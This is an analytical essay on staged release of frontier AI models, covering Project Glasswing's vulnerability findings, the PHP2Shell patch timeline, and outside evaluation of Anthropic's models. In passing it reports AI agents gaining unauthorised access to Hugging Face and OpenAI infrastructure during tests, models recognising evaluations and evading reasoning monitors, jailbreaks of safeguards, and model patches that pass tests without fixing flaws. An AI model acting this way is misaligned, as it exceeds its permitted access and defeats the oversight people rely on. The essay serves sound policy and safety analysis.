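The calculation assumes that somebody notices each failure, which is hard when the failure is a subtly wrong answer or dangerous help that the user doesn't report. It also assumes that early users use the model much as later users will, but fifty security teams may make millions of requests without trying anything a criminal would try.

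Real use also shows whether models are as useful as their test scores suggest. METR's *Notes* (2026) report that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the code by recent AI agents that passed SWE-bench Verified, so this benchmark made the models look more useful than they were.

### Forecasting rare failures

For the most serious harms, even one case may be too many, so a developer would prefer to predict failures before they happen. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for doing this. Because a model's answers vary, a request for dangerous instructions that it nearly always refuses may still succeed occasionally. The researchers estimate how often each test request succeeds, then study how this success rate grows among the most effective requests.

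Here is an invented example. Suppose the best request in 100 succeeds 0.03% of the time, and the best in 1,000 succeeds 1.8% of the time. The natural logarithms of these rates, without their minus signs, are about 8 and 4. The method assumes that this number keeps shrinking by the same factor whenever the number of requests grows tenfold, so it forecasts 2 for the best request in 10,000 and 1 for the best in 100,000. These correspond to success rates of about 14% and 37%. The developer has seen nothing that works even 2% of the time, but it can expect wider use to turn up a request that works more than a third of the time. (The actual method fits a line through the ten most effective test requests.)

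Jones and colleagues tested a forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest success rate among 90,000, 86% of their estimates were within a factor of ten of the actual rate. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

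This could be useful to a developer moving one model from limited access to general release, because a small trial can warn of problems that would appear in wider use. But it only works if later requests resemble the earlier ones, and attackers change their methods when the old ones fail. It also doesn't predict anything about the next model.

### Are the steps becoming too large?

Lessons from one model are more likely to apply to the next if the next is only slightly stronger. In November 2026, METR researchers used OpenAI's newly published figures to measure how quickly its models were changing. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

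If a developer released a new model every six months, each model's loss would be 0.011 lower than the previous model's at the old rate and 0.078 lower at the new rate. To keep the steps as small as before, the developer would have to release a model about every 26 days, which would leave little time to study how people use each one.

In *gw's Shortform*, a forum comment on METR's analysis, gw (2026) offers a less alarming reading of the same data, arguing that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied all its delayed improvements at once. Greg Brockman had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. If that explains the jump, later ones may be smaller, but this one would still have been large for anyone relying on experience with earlier models.

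Loss may also be a misleading measure of the size of a step. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two indices of overall capability do not show the break that appears in OpenAI's loss. This suggests that improvement in the models' measured abilities did not speed up as sharply as improvement in their loss. METR's tentative explanation, published on 5 December, is that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers.

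Loss can also understate the size of a step in capability. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared 19 open-weight models and found that, at the same loss, scores on Epoch AI's capability index still rose by 6.9 points a year. That is about half the yearly gain of the best open-weight models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Closed models may not follow the same pattern.

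The evidence indicates that at least one large step occurred at OpenAI in 2026, but nobody yet knows whether such steps will be normal. Anthropic's record is similarly unclear. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's capability index and found that the data fitted a jump with the Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, but METR could publish very little of the underlying data.

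A fall in loss also doesn't show which abilities a model will gain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph.

### Models that recognise tests

Lessons also carry over poorly from weaker models to stronger ones if a model can recognise a test, an ability called evaluation awareness, and behaves differently when it does. A model might notice that a company's email system contains only six messages, or that someone has left a password suspiciously easy to find. If it then behaves well because it suspects a test, the result is weak evidence of how it would behave in real use.

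In METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor describe using AI agents to examine 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. They found that recent models are getting better at telling the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap. In its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, OpenAI also reported more signs than before that the model could tell when it was being tested. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

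Better test results from one stage to the next can be hard to interpret. The full GPT-5.4 behaved better than its smaller versions on *AM-Bench*, but it may have been better aligned or just better at recognizing that it was being tested. To tell which, a developer needs other evidence, such as records of what the model did in ordinary use.

Real work contains fewer of the clues that let a model recognise a test, which is a good argument for releasing in stages. It is also an argument for monitoring internal use carefully, since a developer's own staff can give a model real work before any customer does. But monitoring helps only if it catches the bad behaviour, and a model that can recognise tests may also learn to recognise when it is being monitored.

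### Which risks stages can reveal

Some harm happens before there is any release to learn from. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. On 19 July, agents also gained unauthorised access to OpenAI's own research infrastructure during evaluations called ExploitGym. dprkay notes this incident and links to OpenAI's brief report. Limiting the number of customers could not have prevented either incident, because the agents were still in testing. Protection had to come from isolating the test systems and monitoring the agents.

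Releasing a weaker model first is best at revealing failures that are fairly common, easy to notice and not disastrous the first time, such as jailbreaks. Within days of Fable 5's launch, Amazon's researchers found a way past its safeguards that earlier testing had missed, and Anthropic trained a filter to block it. A developer can reuse such a filter, or a better way of detecting suspicious accounts, to protect its next model.

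Staged release is much worse at revealing an ability that first appears in the next model, or a failure that a model avoids showing while observed. It is also a poor way to discover a catastrophic risk, because the risk may become evident only when the catastrophe happens. For these risks, a developer has to test the stronger model itself, before and during internal use, and leave a wide margin for what the tests miss. Six months without incidents from a weaker model do not justify a smaller margin.

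## Does limited access protect people, and who is left out?

Limited access lets a developer learn from a small group of users. With Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also wanted limited access to give defenders a head start on attackers. The results so far suggest that finding flaws is now quick. Fixing them is slow, and a fix doesn't protect people until it is running on their own machines.

### How a head start is supposed to work

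The argument for limited access is that defenders can fix software flaws before attackers get a comparable model. Selected organisations use the model to find flaws. Somebody checks that each flaw is real and reports it to the supplier, which may be a large company or a few volunteers. The supplier then publishes a fix, called a patch, and users install it, which removes the flaw from most machines.

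So limited access protects a user from a flaw only if

time to find + time to check and report + time to patch + time to install < time until attackers have the capability

Suppose a partner finds a flaw on day 20. Checking and reporting it take 30 days, the patch takes 14, and a typical user takes another 60 to install it, so that user is safe from day 124. If attackers get a similar model on day 180, the head start has protected the user with 56 days to spare. But if the report first waits 90 days in a queue for checking, the user is not safe until day 214, so attackers have 34 days to find the flaw, even though the partner found it quickly.

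A patch also creates a danger, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Anthropic and others in the industry therefore customarily keep the details of a flaw private for 90 days after discovery, or for about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. But the general release of Fable 5 came only 63 days after Project Glasswing began on 7 April, and from then on defenders' head start depended on Fable 5's safeguards. It also depended on other developers, since Anthropic expected in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview.

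### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

By 22 May, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs much of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

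Later totals are much larger. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's count of at least 129,000 verified flaws found through Glasswing between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software (programs whose code anyone can read and reuse) added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were rated high or critical. The partner figures come from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. These figures don't show how many of the verified flaws partners fixed, and outsiders can't check them. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly patch their own products without any entry in Anthropic's public records.

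The open-source work is easier to track because Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count. The May figures for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which copied them from that page.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
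| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: it was still early in the 90-day window, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and maintainers already had too much to do. The first reason no longer applies. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those first 1,596 reports, or 61%, would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of those reports were probably mistaken, since Anthropic had sent most of them unchecked at the maintainers' request.

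Anthropic also reported in May that serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, but maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 reported by then. The average presumably covers only patched bugs, so it leaves out bugs that are slow to patch.

By November, six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the findings and confirmed 6,009 of them, or 94.2%, as real. The other five-sixths of the findings had not been reviewed. The confirmed total includes flaws that somebody else had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Only 1,862 findings had reached maintainers after an outside review. Anthropic sent another 3,225 directly, and it says human checking is the step that limits the whole process.

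The harshest outside assessment is VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which counts only 217 fixes, compared with the other figure of 629. Cornelißen traced the discrepancy to a difference in definition. The 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the 629 are all the flaws for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. The larger number is the better measure of progress. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain some of the tone, but its complaint about overloaded maintainers is valid.

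Curl, a tool for transferring data, illustrates the load on maintainers. In May its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, spent hours on five "confirmed" Mythos findings and ended up with one low-severity flaw. Of 34 later Anthropic reports that curl published, the project had rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and not yet assessed nine. Since 26 October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only if they are made publicly, because of the "avalanche" from all sources. VulnCheck cites an analysis across projects in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. An inflated rating wastes maintainers' time because they use severity to decide what to fix first.

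Companies patch flaws in their own code faster than open-source maintainers do. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, without needing Mythos. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have patched in seven months.

AI can also write patches, but not yet reliably. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did. Few patches passed. The models often blocked some ways of exploiting a flaw but not others, or added a check that passed the tests without fixing the cause. Six hard cases are a small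 sample, but they suggest that skilled people will remain the bottleneck in patching for a while.

### Flaws found and harm prevented

None of these totals measures harm prevented. Measuring that would require knowing how many of the flaws attackers would otherwise have found and used, how much damage they would have done, and how many users installed the patch in time. Anthropic warns that a released patch may not be widely installed. One of the flaws its model found was in wolfSSL, a security library on billions of devices, and would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a bank's website is genuine. The supplier has patched it, but not all of those devices necessarily have the patch.

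VulnCheck looked for real attacks. It linked 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and found that attackers had exploited two. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. But the low count is equally consistent with limited access having worked, since a flaw that a supplier fixes quietly never appears in a list of attacks.

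By November, the ledger had marked 1,654 findings as duplicates, almost all of them since September. People other than Glasswing's partners are evidently finding many of the same flaws. This does no harm when the other finder is a defender, but it means that a flaw waiting in a queue may not stay secret.

The clearest case of prevented harm in Anthropic's account involved fraud rather than a software flaw. Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a $1.5 million transfer after someone had broken into a customer's email and made fake phone calls.

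### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP, a programming language that runs some 70% of websites, is a test case for whether fixes can reach websites before attackers exploit a flaw. Researchers at the security company Calif, with help from AI, worked out how to use two flaws in PHP, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, to run their own code on other people's servers. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) describes the months of secret work that followed, in which the biggest web hosts were to get fixes before anybody else. The process followed the same steps as a staged model release, except that the head start came from keeping the flaws secret rather than from restricting access to a model.

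*Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (The PHP Foundation, 2026) describes one flaw in which a request that hit PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment could leave behind half-prepared data that PHP would later treat as valid.

Researchers had reported concerning bugs in 2024, but they stayed unfixed because nobody knew how to exploit them. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, calls this technical debt now being charged with interest. The same could happen with Glasswing, whose confirmed findings include bugs that maintainers may never fix because they seem out of an attacker's reach, though a better model may be able to reach them.

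Even after the new reports, slow consensus decision-making and a shortage of specialists delayed work on one flaw for months, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026). A leak of the vulnerability IDs then forced the project to publish its fixes early, on 21 October. Amazon had already recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), so at least one attacker had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently.

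Attacks multiplied once the patches were out. On 22 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that the internet company Cloudflare was counting millions of attempts, though German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. But by 28 October, hackers linked to China had combined PHP2Shell with another exploit to take full control of firewalls, the devices that guard a network's edge. Two of these firewalls belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government, according to Arghire (2026) in *China-Linked Hackers Exploit PHP2Shell to Root Firewalls*. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports 24 compromised firewalls, with targets in four countries. In November, PHP patched seven more critical flaws, and one of these patches completed an October fix that had not fully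 worked, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

There were break-ins, but not the wave of mass hacks that Whittaker and others had expected. Whittaker credits the secrecy and luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. It is hard to say how much each contributed. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. People often ask this when preparation seems to have worked.

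The case suggests that a head start is most useful when a small group can protect many others. A few hosts run a large share of the web's servers, so they could protect many websites before the news became public. Everyone else started on 21 October. Many operators spent that day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the update and how to tell that it had installed, and many servers were running outdated versions.

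### Who has to wait

The main complaint about limited access to models is that it favors organizations that already have the most resources. Glasswing's launch partners included some of the richest companies, which already had large security teams. Anthropic replies that everyone else's software depends on theirs, so fixing it protects billions of people who will never use Mythos. This is a good reason to begin with these companies, but fixing their software does less for a hospital or small business that runs software of its own, or whose supplier was not invited.

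Small maintainers have mostly received reports instead of the model, and they can struggle to handle them. For example, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time, and asks the businesses that depend on PHP for money. Anthropic responded in June by promising, in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the patches installed. In August it started a $35 million fund for organisations that help open-source projects. The fund's purposes include patching, automation and designs that rule out whole classes of attack (TNW, 2026), but it consists of credits for using Claude. These can pay for a model to draft a patch but not for the maintainer's time to check it.

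A more promising answer is to share what the model finds without sharing the model. SecurityWeek reports that Claude Security now scans customers' code with Mythos 5 and returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but customers can't use the model directly. Someone trying to attack other people's systems would get much less from this than from using the model directly. This approach could extend most of the defensive benefit to far more people, if the company can confirm that customers own the code they submit.

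Independent researchers can't test Anthropic's claims about Mythos. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and objects that Anthropic withholds the details of its findings. Britain's AI Security Institute provides some evidence against his first point. It found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-step attacks, although carrying out an attack is not quite the same skill as finding a flaw. Anthropic argues that publishing details of unpatched flaws would endanger users. For findings it has reported or plans to report, it instead publishes a digital fingerprint, so that anyone can later check that the details haven't changed. A fingerprint doesn't show what the flaw is, and most of the 37,966 findings don't have one yet, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust for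 now.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three levels of access. In a test of 50 attack tasks with Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users and 46 for teams with the basic defensive level. At the next level, for teams authorised to carry out test attacks, the safeguards blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did with no safeguards. How much the safeguards block therefore depends heavily on which level Anthropic grants a team.

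Foreign users depend on both the developers and the US government for access. Glasswing had spread to more than 15 countries by the time of the June directive, which briefly shut every foreign national out of Mythos 5, and the government individually approved the first customers for GPT-5.6. The government cites national security, and it can point out that it lifted the June controls within three weeks and that its review of new models remains formally voluntary. But a server in Nairobi runs the same PHP as one in New York, and excluding its operator protects Americans only if the operator is a likely attacker. Otherwise, it leaves one more machine for attackers to take over.

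### Who should choose the early users?

Whoever selects the users can favour allies and customers or exclude critics. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 report by a large group of Stanford University researchers on large models that can be adapted to many tasks, proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access, instead of the developer. One aim was to protect auditors, the outsiders who examine a model for problems. An auditor who needs the developer's permission to see the next model has a reason to go easy on the current one, and the developer can remove an unwelcome auditor without explanation.

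To do that job, a board would have to control renewals as well as first invitations. It would also need money that the developer could not cut off, and enough expertise to spot an applicant who planned to misuse a model like Mythos. Developers would object that they get the blame if a chosen user causes harm, not the board. Letting developers veto applicants, with published reasons, would address much of that objection.

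Nobody used such a board for the restricted releases of 2026. Anthropic chose Glasswing's members, and the government approved OpenAI's preview customers. Government testers in the United States and Britain come closest to the protected auditors, since no developer pays them. But they don't decide who else gets access, and their own early access depends largely on companies' promises. The advisory group in the Glasswing Standard proposal would judge whether a model was safe but wouldn't choose its users. The six firms that check Glasswing's open-source findings, and whose verdicts produce the 94.2% figure, work for Anthropic. Nothing suggests that they have been lenient, but the Stanford proposal was meant to prevent this arrangement.

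## What do published evaluations tell outsiders?

Most people will never use a restricted model, so to judge whether its developer is handling it well, they depend on what the developer and a handful of evaluators publish. For Claude Mythos Preview, the main document is the system card, which Anthropic published on 7 April 2026. It was the company's first system card for a model the public could not use.

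### The Mythos Preview system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is more than 240 pages long. It covers chemical and biological weapons, automated research, hacking, alignment, performance on ordinary tasks and even the model's own welfare. An online digest of the card, *Claude Mythos Preview*, collects the numbers, including these:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws in real software (CyberGym, 1,507 tasks) | 0.67 | 0.83 |
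| Fixing real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 80.8% | 93.9% |
| Average number of critical failures in a virology lab plan written with the model's help | 6.6 | 4.3 |

Mythos Preview solved all 35 Cybench hacking challenges in each of ten attempts. Anthropic acknowledged that the model had saturated many of its most objective tests. The company had to rely more on trends in overall performance, which it called noisy and backward-looking, and on reports from its own staff, which it called "inherently subjective".

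This matters most for automated research. The digest reports that the model improved at between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier trend. Anthropic concluded that something other than AI-accelerated research explained the faster improvement, and that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for AI research. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. Its evidence included a survey in which one of 18 staff thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher.

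To check Anthropic's explanation, an outsider would need to know what its researchers discovered or how much computing power they used. But Anthropic describes the training data only as a proprietary mix of web pages, other datasets and model-written text, and outside analysts have had to guess at the computing power.

The card also does little to help outsiders predict what Anthropic will do next. In a footnote, the company says that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model. Someone who knew the whole policy and every test score could not have predicted that Anthropic would keep Mythos Preview from the public, or known what result would have changed that decision.

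Anthropic openly reported other weaknesses. Late in the process, it found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities, and it was not confident it had found them all. It ran the slowest tests, in which experts probed the model or people used it to plan dangerous work, on an earlier version. It relied on automated tests to show that this version was about as capable as the final one.

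Summaries can also change findings. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether the model could significantly help people with basic training make known weapons. The digest lists that threshold as "likely crossed".

### How much can an outsider check?

Evidence about a model ranges from a company's bare claim to the findings of evaluators who work inside the company. The intermediate kinds are descriptions of the company's methods, tests that others can rerun, and results from independent testers who can use the model.

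A claim published without supporting data is the weakest kind of evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026. It says this figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Outsiders can't count the lines, so they can verify only that Anthropic made the claim. Having the claim on record is still useful if better evidence later contradicts it.

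When a company describes its method, readers can look for mistakes in its reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic wrote about automated research in its February 2026 Risk Report, which covers the dangers of all its models together. Anthropic had again surveyed its staff, but METR thought the results provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier research had found that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

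METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but it based this on its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated an important field of research. Had it relied on the original report alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the non-public evidence Anthropic relied on, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of faster progress. Other readers have little chance of reaching the company's conclusion from the published evidence if professional evaluators could not.

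Outsiders need less trust in a developer's results when anyone can rerun the tests. A person with hosted access to Claude Fable 5.2 can run a public coding benchmark and compare the score with Anthropic's. This can confirm the score, but not whether the score is meaningful. Rerunning tests works badly for the abilities that matter most for staged release. Anyone who ran a hacking benchmark on Fable would mostly be testing its classifiers, which pass risky requests to a weaker model. Only selected organisations had access to Mythos Preview, and their terms restricted them to using it for cybersecurity.

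Independent testers can get around this if the developer gives them access. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) tested it through an API, sent Anthropic a questionnaire and interviewed a researcher. METR judged the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results are easy to check. Its main evidence was a test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

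Such testing can verify what a model does on tasks that its developer did not choose. METR did the work unpaid, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. By the time the summary appeared, METR was also directing readers to a later study based on much more internal information. METR had learned through API access what the model could do, but not how much it was speeding up Anthropic's research.

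### Evaluators inside the company

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

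The following month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving such access to a METR team. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture and talking to other organisations. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff got company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of the METR team's risk analysis.

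That is a real change. Anthropic did have a veto over a lighter review that METR published the same month, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but redacted nothing. The comparison with banking makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because a bank supervisor can legally demand information, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

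Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a study of more than eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, in which METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. With the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for analysing data.

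METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, but other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

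Comparing the public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report with a private one produced the most revealing result. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

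A factor of two matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling in the pace of AI progress. METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the public version would have been much more confident that the models had not crossed it.

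Access therefore partly worked, because METR found and published a discrepancy that no outsider could have found. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know where evidence is missing. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check.

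Six weeks earlier, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had argued against relying on verdicts alone. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify. Cotra argues that evaluators should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views and tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

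Cotra is right about the danger. An outsider who accepts METR's verdict has replaced trust in Anthropic with trust in METR. This is still an improvement, because METR is a non-profit funded by donations and was willing to contradict Anthropic. But Anthropic could decline individual requests for information, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. A test that anyone can rerun reveals less about a company than an evaluator inside it can, but readers can check the result themselves.

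Some work inside AI companies produces evidence that is easier to explain without revealing secrets. Readers don't need to see a training budget, for example, to understand that an attack got past a monitor. METR's *Updates* record that a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks in 2026 trying to defeat OpenAI's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR researcher had done the same at Anthropic in March, with a similar result.

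### Models that nobody has released

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, after a 24-hour alignment review that the company had never required before. Anthropic published the system card 42 days later. The gap was at least as long for Mythos 5.2, because METR's observations date from 23 September, 47 days before the model's release.

Before its release, a model may already be helping to build its successor or misbehaving on company systems. If a developer reports only when it releases a model, outsiders may never hear of one that it uses internally and then replaces. In a January 2025 post, METR argues that testing before release is therefore an inadequate way to manage risk.

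The alternative is to report on all of a company's models at fixed intervals, whether or not it sells them. METR tried this in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk from AI agents that the four companies used internally between 16 February and 16 March. Anthropic started using Mythos Preview during that period, six weeks before it published the model's system card.

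Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. In the August edition, it disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and that it discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers and revised its earlier estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

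Anthropic had not noticed the gap, so no system card from those eleven months could have disclosed it. Regular reports give a company a reason to recheck safeguards it has already described as working.

Scheduled reports can also be slow. The August report covered events only up to 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi comments that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. If Anthropic had begun using a new model on 16 July and published its next report six months after the August one, in mid-February, outsiders would have waited about seven months to read about the model. If the next report had come after three months, they would have waited about four. Both waits are much longer than 42 days. A fixed schedule limits the delay, so it works best alongside reports on new models rather than in place of them.

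A company could shorten the wait with little effort by publishing the date on which each new model becomes available to most of its employees. Brinsa calls this one of the most useful dates in METR's assessment, since it puts released and unreleased models on the same timeline. A loss curve that includes unreleased models, such as the one Kaplan published for Anthropic in December, can similarly show outsiders that a stronger model exists. It can also show how well the model predicts text, but not whether it can do a specific task such as hacking into a bank.

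Anthropic's September measures of AI-led research, agent oversight and computing power are meant to show what its models are doing inside the company. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that the first two respond to a worry that AI will move from collaborating with people to leading, for instance by choosing the direction of research. Deciding when that has happened takes judgement, so two companies might count differently.

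Anthropic considers computing power one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. That is plausible, since companies receive invoices for chips and electricity. But the share of computing power counted as making models more capable depends on how a company labels its projects. Anthropic published only a snapshot of the three measures, and expects the numbers to change if companies agree to slow down. The measures will be more informative once there are several snapshots, preferably from more than one company.

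### What the law requires

Two sets of rules now govern much of what frontier developers disclose: California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and the EU's code of practice, which companies can choose to follow to meet their duties under the AI Act.

| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Fullest duties fall on | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
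| At release | A public report with summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role | A full report to the EU's AI Office, and a public summary where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Between releases | Summaries of risks from internal use to a state emergency office, normally every three months | Updated reports to the AI Office on the most capable models, generally at least every six months |
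| Companies may withhold | Trade secrets and security details, if they describe and justify the redactions | Commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken safeguards |

SB 53 counts a model as deployed once a developer makes it available to a third party for use, so limited access probably triggers the public report, as general release does. But neither set of rules entitles the public to learn about a model while only its developer is using it. That information goes to officials. They may use it well, but outsiders have to trust them to, and can't easily judge their expertise and independence either.

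Anthropic supported the state disclosure laws, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and that governments need to play a larger part. This is partly an admission that Anthropic's own reports are not enough, since disclosing a risk does not oblige anyone to reduce it.

Companies also vary widely in how much they disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores them on 100 questions about topics such as training data, computing power, testing and the effects of their models. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers changed the questions and the list of companies between the two editions, which may explain some of the fall.

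The index measures how much a company reveals, not whether the evidence supports its conclusions. IBM's high score shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions, but IBM was not building frontier models, so it had less dangerous information to withhold. A frontier developer could raise its score considerably by describing its data and suppliers, without publishing any more tests of hacking or sabotage.

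### What disclosure costs

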